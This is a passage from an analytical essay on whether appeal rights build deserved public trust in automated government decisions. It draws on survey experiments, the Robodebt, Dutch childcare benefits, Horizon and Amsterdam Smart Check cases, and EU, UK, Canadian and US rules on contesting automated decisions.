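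Horvath and colleagues found little sign that human involvement in a decision made up for the lack of an appeal. People may see the two as different kinds of protection. An applicant can start an appeal, but can't make an official, who works for the body that makes the decision, look at the case again.

The choices suggest that people value both reasons to trust and the ability to distrust. For visas, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% made a system 10 percentage points more likely to be picked, about as much as adding an appeal. But each person chose between two systems that both used AI, so we can't tell whether an appeal would make anyone trust such a system. "Appeal possible" could also mean anything from a quick phone call to a year in the courts. It is also hard to imagine what an official who makes 25% of a decision does, which may partly explain why people cared so little about the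 official's share.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described appeals in more detail, but for a bank rather than a public body. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application an algorithm had rejected. Kim could not contest the rejection in some versions, but in others could object and send new information to the same system, or ask a person who had not been involved to make a new decision. The researchers also varied whether a bank employee checked the algorithm's less certain decisions, whether Kim got an explanation, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

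Participants thought the process considerably fairer if Kim could contest the decision, and the kind of appeal made little difference. They thought it no fairer when an employee checked uncertain cases, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured there being no effect, rather than merely failing to show one. In an exploratory analysis, the employee's involvement even made the process seem slightly less consistent and more open to bias. Yet in their written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, for instance to deal with borderline cases. They often wanted a person Kim could talk to, which an employee who only checks uncertain cases does not provide.

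Part of the measured effect of an appeal comes from the questionnaire. One of its seven questions about procedure asked, in effect, whether the decision could be corrected, and ratings on that question improved by far the most. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process also improved but remained negative, so participants evidently did not equate a right to object after the decision with being heard before it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one.

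The same researchers mention an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs made people think an algorithm's decision was fairer. Their own experiment, with only 267 participants across 24 versions, was too small to show much about how appeals combine with other features. Yurrita later worked on a study closer to public administration, in which 21 people who had rented out their homes were interviewed about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. The interviewees wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and a clear answer about who was responsible. Most survey respondents read only a sentence saying that an appeal is possible, which offers none of these.

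The most direct evidence about trust comes from surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarizes the results. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' basic opposition.

These findings are compatible, because people may prefer a system that allows appeals to one that doesn't, and think it fairer, while trusting neither.

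The surveys also found that benefit recipients trusted AI less than other people did. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A minister who relies on a survey of the general public may therefore be badly wrong about how much the people who depend on a welfare system trust it.

### Announcing good behaviour

If an appeal raises trust only a little, a government might instead give people more reasons to trust. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested whether announcing safeguards can do this. In two Belgian experiments, all participants read about three hypothetical federal projects: one to find potholes, one to select tax returns for fraud inspections, and one to track crowds through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy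 and that it was not always clear how AI reached a decision.

Some participants then read about safeguards. In the first experiment, these were supervision by independent lawyers, a promise that every decision would be fully explainable and serve citizens' interests, and limits on the data. In the second, they were human evaluation of the computer's results, checks for discrimination, and secure records of who had looked at people's data. Reading about the safeguards made little difference to trust or support. There was weak evidence that the messages about discrimination and security helped, but Kleizen and colleagues do not consider this result robust.

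People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better. For example, those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, whatever they read. One participant commented that an office had withheld benefits because a computer had confused a date of theirs with their mother's. Reading a paragraph about safeguards is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

In interviews, Kleizen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between officials, who expected to earn trust by improving each project, and campaign groups, who judged new projects by past scandals elsewhere.

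Participants received no reasons to trust, only promises from the party that wanted their trust, with no test results and no record of promises kept. It was fairly sensible of them not to be persuaded, and their response doesn't show that the public is indifferent to such reasons. Wuttke and colleagues did raise trust with a short text, but they asked people to imagine that AI had already made the service faster. A stipulated result like this is closer to evidence than a promise is.

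None of the Belgian announcements offered people a way to challenge a decision either. The closest thing was the promise that every decision would be explainable, which would help someone who had somewhere to take a complaint.

### Why more trust would not mean deserved trust

Even if a better experiment found that adding an appeal raised trust by a full point, the system might not deserve the extra trust. Suppose two benefit offices each wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year and tell them all that they may appeal. If 100 people appeal at each office, the first might correct 90 decisions and the second only 2. A survey that described both offices only as having an appeals process would find the same rise in trust for both. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that an appeal adds to legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical".

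Some evidence suggests that people don't make this distinction from a short description. An explanation of which facts had counted against the application would have let Kim make a much better appeal. Yet Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that an appeal improved participants' view of the procedure more when Kim had this explanation than when Kim did not. Participants seem to have given the bank credit for offering an appeal without considering whether Kim had anything to say in it.

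Trust can also be high because people know too little. The hard-to-contest versions used by Wuttke and colleagues contained all the text about benefits, so both groups could have been reading about the same system. The group that trusted the government most had not been told about the drawback. A government that cared only about its ratings might publish the processing times and say nothing about the appeals.

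Trust may also depend on whether people get the outcome they wanted. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups voted on proposals. One participant was happy with the process when a proposal passed but questioned its legitimacy when one failed. Others wanted a sentence or two about why a proposal had failed, or a chance to revise it. An appeals office that reversed every refusal, including the correct ones, would probably please claimants, but it would no longer be deciding who qualifies.

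Low trust also does not show that appeals are worthless. The benefit recipients who remained opposed to AI despite a right of appeal may have judged accurately, from experience, that appeals are hard to use. A right of appeal that worked could still get them their money back.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers mean different things by trust. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that the word appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust. It could refer to a machine's reliability or to faith in an institution. They warn that, without clearer terms, researchers may confuse their hopes with their findings. Only 12.4% of the works used survey experiments. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, which can show that trust correlates with another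 attitude, but not which causes the other.

### An experiment that would separate the two conditions

To find out what each condition contributes, researchers would have to vary them independently and make both real. Suppose 1,200 volunteers each do an hour's proofreading for a £20 bonus. They all do it well enough to earn the bonus, but software decides who gets it. The software wrongly refuses 2% of people in one half of the group and 20% in the other. Everybody sees an independent tester's report of the true error rate for their half. Within each half, a coin toss decides who may ask for a review by a person who sees the work and the software's reasons and can reverse the decision.

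This gives four groups of 300. Afterwards everyone rates from 1 to 7 how much they trust whoever runs the scheme. The invented ratings below show three patterns the researchers might find.

| Group | Each condition adds trust | People need both | Only accuracy matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, with review | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% wrong, no review | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% wrong, with review | 4 | 3 | 3 |
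| 20% wrong, no review | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first pattern, a review adds one point however accurate the software is. In the second, it adds two points to accurate software and nothing to inaccurate software, which is roughly what we should expect if a serious lack of either condition makes a system seem illegitimate. The third would suggest that people care about being treated correctly and not about being able to object. Horvath and colleagues varied accuracy and appeals independently, so their data might show which pattern fits people's choices, but every combination they report includes human involvement.

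The coin toss matters because people may take an offer of review as a sign that an office is confident in its decisions. If they know that chance decided who could have a review, they can't draw this conclusion, and any extra trust must come from something else, such as the protection the review gives them.

A further group would get a sham review, a form that returns the same answer whatever anyone writes. The researchers could measure trust before anyone received a decision and again after everyone who wanted a review had received one. If the sham raised trust as much as the real review both times, people would be responding to the offer of a review rather than its results. If trust collapsed after people used the sham, it would depend at least partly on whether the review worked. Afterwards, the researchers would have to explain the deception and pay everyone the full bonus.

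Researchers should also record what people do. With the less accurate software, 60 of the 300 people in a group would lose a bonus they had earned. If 50 of them asked for a real review and 45 won, 15 would still be wrongly refused, and researchers could compare that number with the trust ratings. Separate questions could measure reliance (whether people would spend the bonus before it arrived) and trust (whether they thought the organisers would answer for a mistake).

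*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes a similar experiment, not yet run, on public deliberation in which software chooses which arguments participants see. Two matched groups would see the same arguments, but only one could check how the software had chosen them. Researchers would record whether people disputed the choice, whether the disputes ended, and how much people trusted the outcome. Showing both groups the same arguments is a good way to isolate the effect of the ability to distrust, because a difference in trust could not come from one group getting better results.

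Some researchers have used more than written descriptions. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk of the kind a town hall might install, to study how the stakes of a decision and the division of work between humans and AI affect people's views. They used the *Wizard-of-Oz* method, in which a person secretly does some of what the machine appears to do. The same method would suit an experiment on appeals, but with many more participants.

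A public body could run a version of the experiment on real decisions by making the right of appeal easier to use for some people, since taking it away from anyone would be unethical. HMRC might send half of the parents it questions its usual letter, and the other half a single page that names the missing flight and gives a phone number for someone who can look at their payroll record. Six months later, it could ask both groups how much they trust HMRC and count how many eligible families in each group had lost a payment.

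## Whether people can use the ability to distrust: four public cases

Survey experiments show what people think of an appeal they have read about. We need inquiries, judgments and news reports to learn how appeals fare against a public body that trusts its computer, and four cases are unusually well documented. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, people objected for years before the state accepted that it was wrong. Amsterdam gave up its program after one summer of real use.

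### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that reclaimed benefits from people who, according to its software, had earned more than they reported. The software followed a fixed rule. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, and if the average was higher than what the person had reported while on benefits, the government treated this as a sign of overpayment.

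Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income whenever earnings are uneven. Suppose a student receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, earns nothing and truthfully reports this. She leaves the benefit, finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If nobody who earns that much qualifies for the benefit, she appears to owe all 13 payments, or A$6,500, when she owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who studied averaging for the later inquiry, notes that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

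The tax figures were genuine, so people had a reason to trust them as yearly totals, but the figures did not show when anyone had earned the money. The government left the alleged debtors to prove that, much as HMRC left Maeve to prove that she lived in Newry. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

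People could appeal, and many who did won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members struck down averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling against it would have been public.

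The institutions that were supposed to act for everybody did little better. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. The commission's report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). It also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the watchdogs that Sztompka would have people keep in reserve. The New Daily (2023) reports that government officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was lawful.

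Court action finally worked. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every averaged debt to zero. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Few people would hire a lawyer over A$2,000, since the fees could easily exceed the debt. Combining the claims in a class action made them large enough for a law firm to take on.

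Counts of those harmed vary. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, including those who never paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a court approved a further settlement in June 2026, the largest in any Australian class action, bringing the government's costs to more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme has therefore cost the government more than all the unlawful debts it raised, and some victims waited until nearly 11 years after it began for compensation.

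### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learned score to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The score was only one cause, since other families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used.

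A rigid reading of the law ruined many families, because it let officials reclaim a whole year's benefit when a parent had missed a signature or a small contribution. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible for putting things right, lists five signs that officials had prejudged a parent. They had stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, run a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for a missing paper, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials could do all of this without a computer, and an accurate score would not have prevented it.

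Parents could object and then go to court. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the rigid reading of the law, so even a parent with a good lawyer usually lost. A parent who really had missed a signature needed the court to change that reading, whereas Maeve only had to show that HMRC had her facts wrong. Journalists and a few persistent MPs exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

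Parents have had to keep challenging the state to get compensation. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the finance ministry's answers to MPs, reports 43,753 recognised victims and costs of about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Victims receive about €40,400 on average after a full assessment. The committee that advises on objections takes 21 weeks, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision. Judges have set 17,937 deadlines for the recovery office to decide cases, and it has missed 14,083 of them, or nearly four in five.

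When the office misses such a date, it can owe the parent a penalty payment. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments were no longer an effective incentive. Parents had won in court, but the office did not, and perhaps could not, do what the judge ordered. One of the commissions that assess extra damages would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the ministry has been moving parents to other routes. A foundation that runs one of these routes handles about 300 claims a month and would need to handle 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

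Some of the children are now bringing their own claims. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions from three MPs, cites a judgment published on 25 November 2026 in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. The government had promised to re-examine the files of children whom the authorities took from their homes, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it is not doing so for now.

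### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was accounting software that the state-owned British Post Office installed in its branches. It calculated how much money a branch should have, without learning from past cases or making predictions. If the till contained less, the Post Office held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Faults in the software caused it to report shortfalls that did not exist.

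Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there were 90 convictions, most of them after the software first came into use in 1996. The yearly number rose from about eight to more than 50. Anyone who saw both figures had reason to ask whether subpostmasters had suddenly become dishonest or the new software was wrong.

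The law made this question hard to raise in an individual trial. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this requirement removed, and that the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament then repealed the rule. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

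Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £16,000, but the subpostmaster counts £12,000 and is sure she has taken nothing. The prosecutor produces the printout, and the court presumes it is right. She has a formal right to challenge the computer, but she lacks the grounds to do it. The best evidence would be a record of the same fault at other branches, and the Post Office and its supplier have those records.

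The old rule might not have saved her, because a prosecutor could have satisfied it with a statement from somebody who believed that Horizon worked, as many people at the Post Office apparently did. Requiring proof that a system works helps a defendant only if someone who doubts the system can examine it.

As with Robodebt, people succeeded by acting together. The magazine Computer Weekly published several subpostmasters' stories in 2009, but only in December 2019 did a group of 555 subpostmasters win a High Court judgment that Horizon had faults that could cause shortfalls. Their lawsuit had forced the Post Office to disclose records of known errors. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing the case. On 24 May 2024, 25 years after the first of these convictions, an Act of Parliament quashed those that remained, so people no longer had to appeal one by one.

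The Act did not end everybody's case. DWP had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 they were still waiting for DWP to review their cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Holding people responsible is also proving slow. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reports that the board that advises on compensation fears investigations of the Post Office's lawyers could fail because the legal regulators have too few powers.

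As far as anyone outside the ministry can tell, courts still presume that a computer was working correctly, as they did when they convicted the subpostmasters, even though those convictions no longer stand. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice acknowledged that Horizon had "proved" this presumption flawed, and it asked for views in January 2025. The call for evidence has closed and the government has since changed, but the official page, the ministry's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), records no outcome.

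There is an argument for keeping some presumption that devices work. The ministry is concerned that trials could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. For example, a driver who failed a breath test could demand an expert witness on the breathalyser. Probable Futures, an academic project, proposes putting the burden of proof on the prosecution and varying the scrutiny by type of system, with the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules and the most for complex systems that work with probabilities.

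That is a sensible way to limit the delay, but the type of system is a poor guide to the danger, since Horizon was closer to a calculator than to a neural network. I'd give more weight to how well each side can investigate a fault. If a breathalyser in one police station reads too high, it may be wrong in the same way for hundreds of drivers who will never meet, while the police can test it in an afternoon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a fault in the courts' own software that lost or overwrote evidence.

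### The Amsterdam pilot

Amsterdam knew about the national scandal and tried to avoid repeating it. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants for social assistance and find more faulty applications among those it investigated. At the time, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a classifier that used 15 features to estimate whether an application deserved investigation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

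The city offered far more reasons to trust Smart Check than the governments behind the other three systems did. It chose a type of model whose results people can trace to particular features, left out gender and nationality, and tested for bias. It took advice from the consultancy Deloitte and the city's own privacy bodies. It listed the system in a public register and gave journalists the model and much of the documentation.

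The people it would score still objected. Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit claimants and their representatives. One member, Anke van der Vliet, told the journalists about the system, "We distrusted it from the start." City staff presented the plan in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council formally advised them to stop. The council said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other features, then went ahead.

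In its first test, the model was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality on two measures and against Dutch applicants on a third, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| People wrongly flagged, as a share of | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants whose application was in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
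| Applicants whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the top-row measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. Staff then gave past cases different weights in training depending on whether the person had a Western nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants on that measure nearly disappeared, but the gap on the bottom-row measure grew, and full-time parents fared worse than before compared with other people.

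In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. The city's platform gives a more favourable account, in which Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method. Both accounts report that the city could not rule out discrimination.

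One likely cause of the extra investigations is a mismatch between the training data and the applicants. In the training data, more than half of the cases deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A threshold that suited the training data would flag too many people in daily use, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction.

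In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge, stopped the project. He later said that if he had defended a biased algorithm, "there would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me". Sztompka's theory predicts this deterrence. Groot Wassink acted because he expected other politicians to see the test results and use them against him.

The Participation Council's effect is harder to judge. The city's platform credits it with a crucial role, and it did get some features removed. But its advice was not binding, and the project ran for another 20 months until the bias test stopped it. The objection that scoring everyone was disproportionate would have applied equally to a model that passed the test. Amsterdam has had no Participation Council since 2024.

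Staff again choose which claimants to investigate. The city's own test found that staff wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, much as the pilot had. Nobody ran a pilot before letting staff do this, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

### How the four systems compare

| | Type of software | People affected | Time until correction | What worked |
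|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Over 400,000 with unlawful debts | Over 4 years | Court action |
| Dutch affair | Learned score, with a rigid rule for reclaiming money | 43,753 recognised victims | About 6 years, with compensation unfinished | Press, MPs and an inquiry |
| Horizon | Ordinary accounting program | Over 900 convicted | 20 years to the judgment, 25 to the Act | A group lawsuit, then legislation |
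| Amsterdam | Learned score | Nearly 1,600 applications | Months | The city's own bias test |

Fixed rules and ordinary programs did most of the damage in these cases. This may only reflect what governments use, since Parviainen and colleagues report that most public systems of this kind follow rules that people wrote. Still, the cases show that a simple system can be as hard to challenge as a complicated one. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, and its victims understood quite well what was wrong with it, but nobody was required to stop using the rule once a tribunal had rejected it.

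### Why a better appeals process can look worse

Public bodies often defend a system by pointing out how few of its decisions are overturned on appeal. Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 decisions a year and get 5,000 wrong. Only people who received a wrong decision appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed. The first agency has a long form and a short deadline, so 10% of those wronged appeal. The second explains its decisions and takes appeals by phone, so 60% of those wronged appeal.

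| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 3,000 |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 2,400 |
| Errors left standing | 4,600 | 2,600 |
| Error rate the agency may report | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The second agency corrects six times as many errors, so its reported error rate is six times as high. A minister who compared the two rates would praise the first agency. The second would still look worse if it halved its mistakes to 2,500, because it would then correct 1,200 and report 1.2%. The easiest way for an agency to lower its reported rate is to make its form longer, because it then corrects fewer errors.

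A random sample would show that the two agencies are equally inaccurate. Among 1,000 decisions from either, a checker should find 50 errors, give or take about 14. But the check works only if it doesn't rely on the rule in doubt. Someone who checked a sample of Robodebt's debts by averaging the incomes again would have found them all correct.

The Dutch case allows a rough version of this comparison. The recovery office first gave each parent who came forward a quick test, and later a full assessment, for which they did not have to object. In the full assessment, the office recognised 14,805 parents it had rejected in the quick test. Nearly 14,000 parents then objected to a rejection in the full assessment, and by March 2026 objections had led the office to recognise only 92 more. The difference suggests that a second review can find many more errors when people don't have to ask for it,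 although fewer errors were probably left by the objection stage and thousands of objections were still open.

### Who pays for distrust

In three of the four cases, the state made a claim against someone and left that person to disprove it. This saves the agency time, but it can take more of the public's time, which doesn't appear in the agency's budget. For example, an official might need one hour to check an alleged debt with an employer, while the debtor might need ten hours to find old payslips.

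The state paid later, and on a much larger scale. Amsterdam's experiment cost roughly €535,000, including Deloitte's fee. A councillor complained, fairly, that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to claimants, but the city bore most of that cost itself and found the fault after 1,600 applications. Australia learned of its program's fault through the courts, after it had raised debts against more than 400,000 people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a national scheme handles far more cases than a city pilot. The order of events matters more. Amsterdam paid to test its program before relying on it, while the other three relied on theirs and left the burden of challenging it to the people they accused.

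A state can also compensate too many people, which may delay help for other victims. In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more, and that this had delayed help for others. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes the findings. If the findings are right, the mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. The ministry calls the report incorrect and incomplete. It says its records show that the tax authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. It has refused to assess everybody again, partly because this would put families through more uncertainty.

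Both sides have a point. The state had treated honest parents as frauds, so it could hardly demand perfect paperwork from them again. But it could no longer tell from its own files whom it had wronged, so it had to choose between doubting victims and paying people it had not harmed. Either way, people at the back of the queue waited longer.

### What famous failures can show

I chose these cases partly because they are well documented, largely as a result of becoming scandals. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often public systems fail. Parviainen and colleagues cite research that found more than 60 cancelled or paused projects in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, but nobody knows how many systems those countries were running. The Dutch government's register alone lists over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, according to Digital Government's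 *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). It includes smart traffic lights as well as risk profiles, so dividing even a complete count of Dutch scandals by 1,300 would not give a useful failure rate.

The cases also cannot prove that the burden of proof caused the harm. Tax offices in many countries ask people to prove their expenses, mostly without scandal. Testing the idea would require comparing similar systems that place the burden on different parties, including systems that journalists have not covered.

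The well-known cases may also make challenges look more successful than they usually are. We know about Horizon because 555 people found each other, a law firm took their case and a judge believed them. If a program wrongly refuses small sums to people who never discover that others have the same problem, there will be no judgment. On the other hand, lists of scandals also leave out offices that correct their mistakes within a week.

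The cases can still refute a general claim, because one clear counterexample is enough, however unusual it is. Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted for more than four years in a democracy with tribunals, ombudsmen and a free press. Such institutions therefore do not guarantee that errors are corrected quickly or that people have all the ability to distrust that they need.

To get a fairer sample, researchers could take a register of automated systems and randomly select 100 that make decisions about individuals. They could ask each organisation how many people had challenged a decision, how many had won, and whether it had then looked for others with the same problem. They would also have to check some of the unchallenged decisions themselves. Some organisations probably could not say whether they had looked for others affected, which would be useful to know before another scandal.

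## What the law must provide for a challenge to be real

Robodebt's victims could win at a tribunal without stopping the government from using the same faulty method on other people. A right of appeal is therefore only part of the ability to distrust. A claimant also has to find out that software was involved, get the evidence and reach somebody who can change the decision, and somebody then has to fix the system.

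Legal scholars have studied these gaps since at least 2008, when the law professor Danielle Citron published *Technological Due Process*. Due process is the US constitutional rule that governments must follow fair procedures before they take away someone's liberty or property. The Supreme Court has applied it to welfare benefits since 1970. In one of Citron's examples, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. The programmers had in effect made new policy without debate, and the people it affected couldn't see it.

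Citron wanted every system to keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Officials who heard appeals would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. Agencies would publish their code, test it on sample cases before using it, and leave discretionary decisions to people.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify laws by whether they spell out how a challenge works or only require that one be possible, and by whether they define a wrong decision or only provide a procedure. American law on credit card bills defines a billing error and sets out the procedure. A customer has 60 days to write in, the card company must settle the matter within 90, and it can't try to collect the disputed sum in the meantime. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions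 but doesn't describe how, so a European refused a loan by a computer may have a less clear procedure to follow than an American disputing a restaurant charge.

### Seven steps from a letter to a correction

Combined with the proposals in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, this work suggests seven things that Maeve would need.

1. HMRC tells her that software picked out her claim, and how she can object.
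2. It gives her the reasons that actually led to the decision, in her case the missing return flight.
3. She and the reviewer can see the record, including the airline data and any notes by staff.
4. She has enough time to reply, and somebody to help her if she needs it.
5. A reviewer who is independent of the people who made the decision looks at the evidence afresh and can change the outcome.
6. If she is right, she gets her money back, along with any bank charges.
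7. HMRC finds out whether the same fault has affected other families, and corrects it for them too.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that an office's failure to reply in time should not count as a refusal. The office should not be able to take away reviewers' right to see the record, including material about the system itself when a decision depended on it. Reviewers should have to answer each substantial point in the terms used in the office's published rules. People could petition to change a rule, and the office would periodically review recurring problems.

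The early steps matter a great deal because people drop out at each one, and even an excellent tribunal is of limited use to people who never learn they have a case. If an office wrongs 1,000 people, and one in five of those remaining gives up or gets stuck at each of the first five steps, only 328 get a fair review (1,000 × 0.8⁵). Making one step perfect and leaving the others alone raises the number to 410.

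### What the EU court has required

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made the first few steps more secure. Both concern the GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant would have had no effective way to challenge the refusal, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency had made no decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

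Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) stress in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the court looked at how the whole process worked, and that it did not matter whether an employee had the formal power to decide otherwise. A public body therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. But nobody yet knows how strongly an official must rely on a score before the rule applies.

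The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone operator in Austria that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. Durham's police could have given this kind of explanation by rerunning the 24-year-old's forecast without the murder count. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

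The words "actually applied" matter for language models, which can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a decision if they have no idea why it was made. A manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

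Article 22 allows fully automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when the person has consented, or when a law authorises them. In the first two cases, it gives the person the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, which would include most of those made by a benefits office, it requires only suitable safeguards and leaves legislators to choose them. Aoife's protection in Dundalk would therefore depend largely on the Irish law that authorised the classifier.

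### Current law measured against the steps

The table compares five sets of rules on automated decisions. General law fills some of the gaps in them. People can already appeal many benefits decisions to a tribunal, and freedom of information laws can give them access to documents.

| | GDPR (EU) | AI Act (EU) | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Memorandum M-25-21 (US) |
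|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with serious effects | Based on the output of high-risk AI | No meaningful human involvement, with serious effects | Federal decisions that software makes or supports | AI is a principal basis, with serious effects |
| In force | 2018 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 from 2 December 2027; 85 and 86 since 2 August 2026, but 86 has no practical effect yet | February 2026 | April 2020 | April 2025, with a year to comply |
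| Notice of software | Yes | Yes (Article 26) | Yes | Yes | Public list of uses, but no personal notice |
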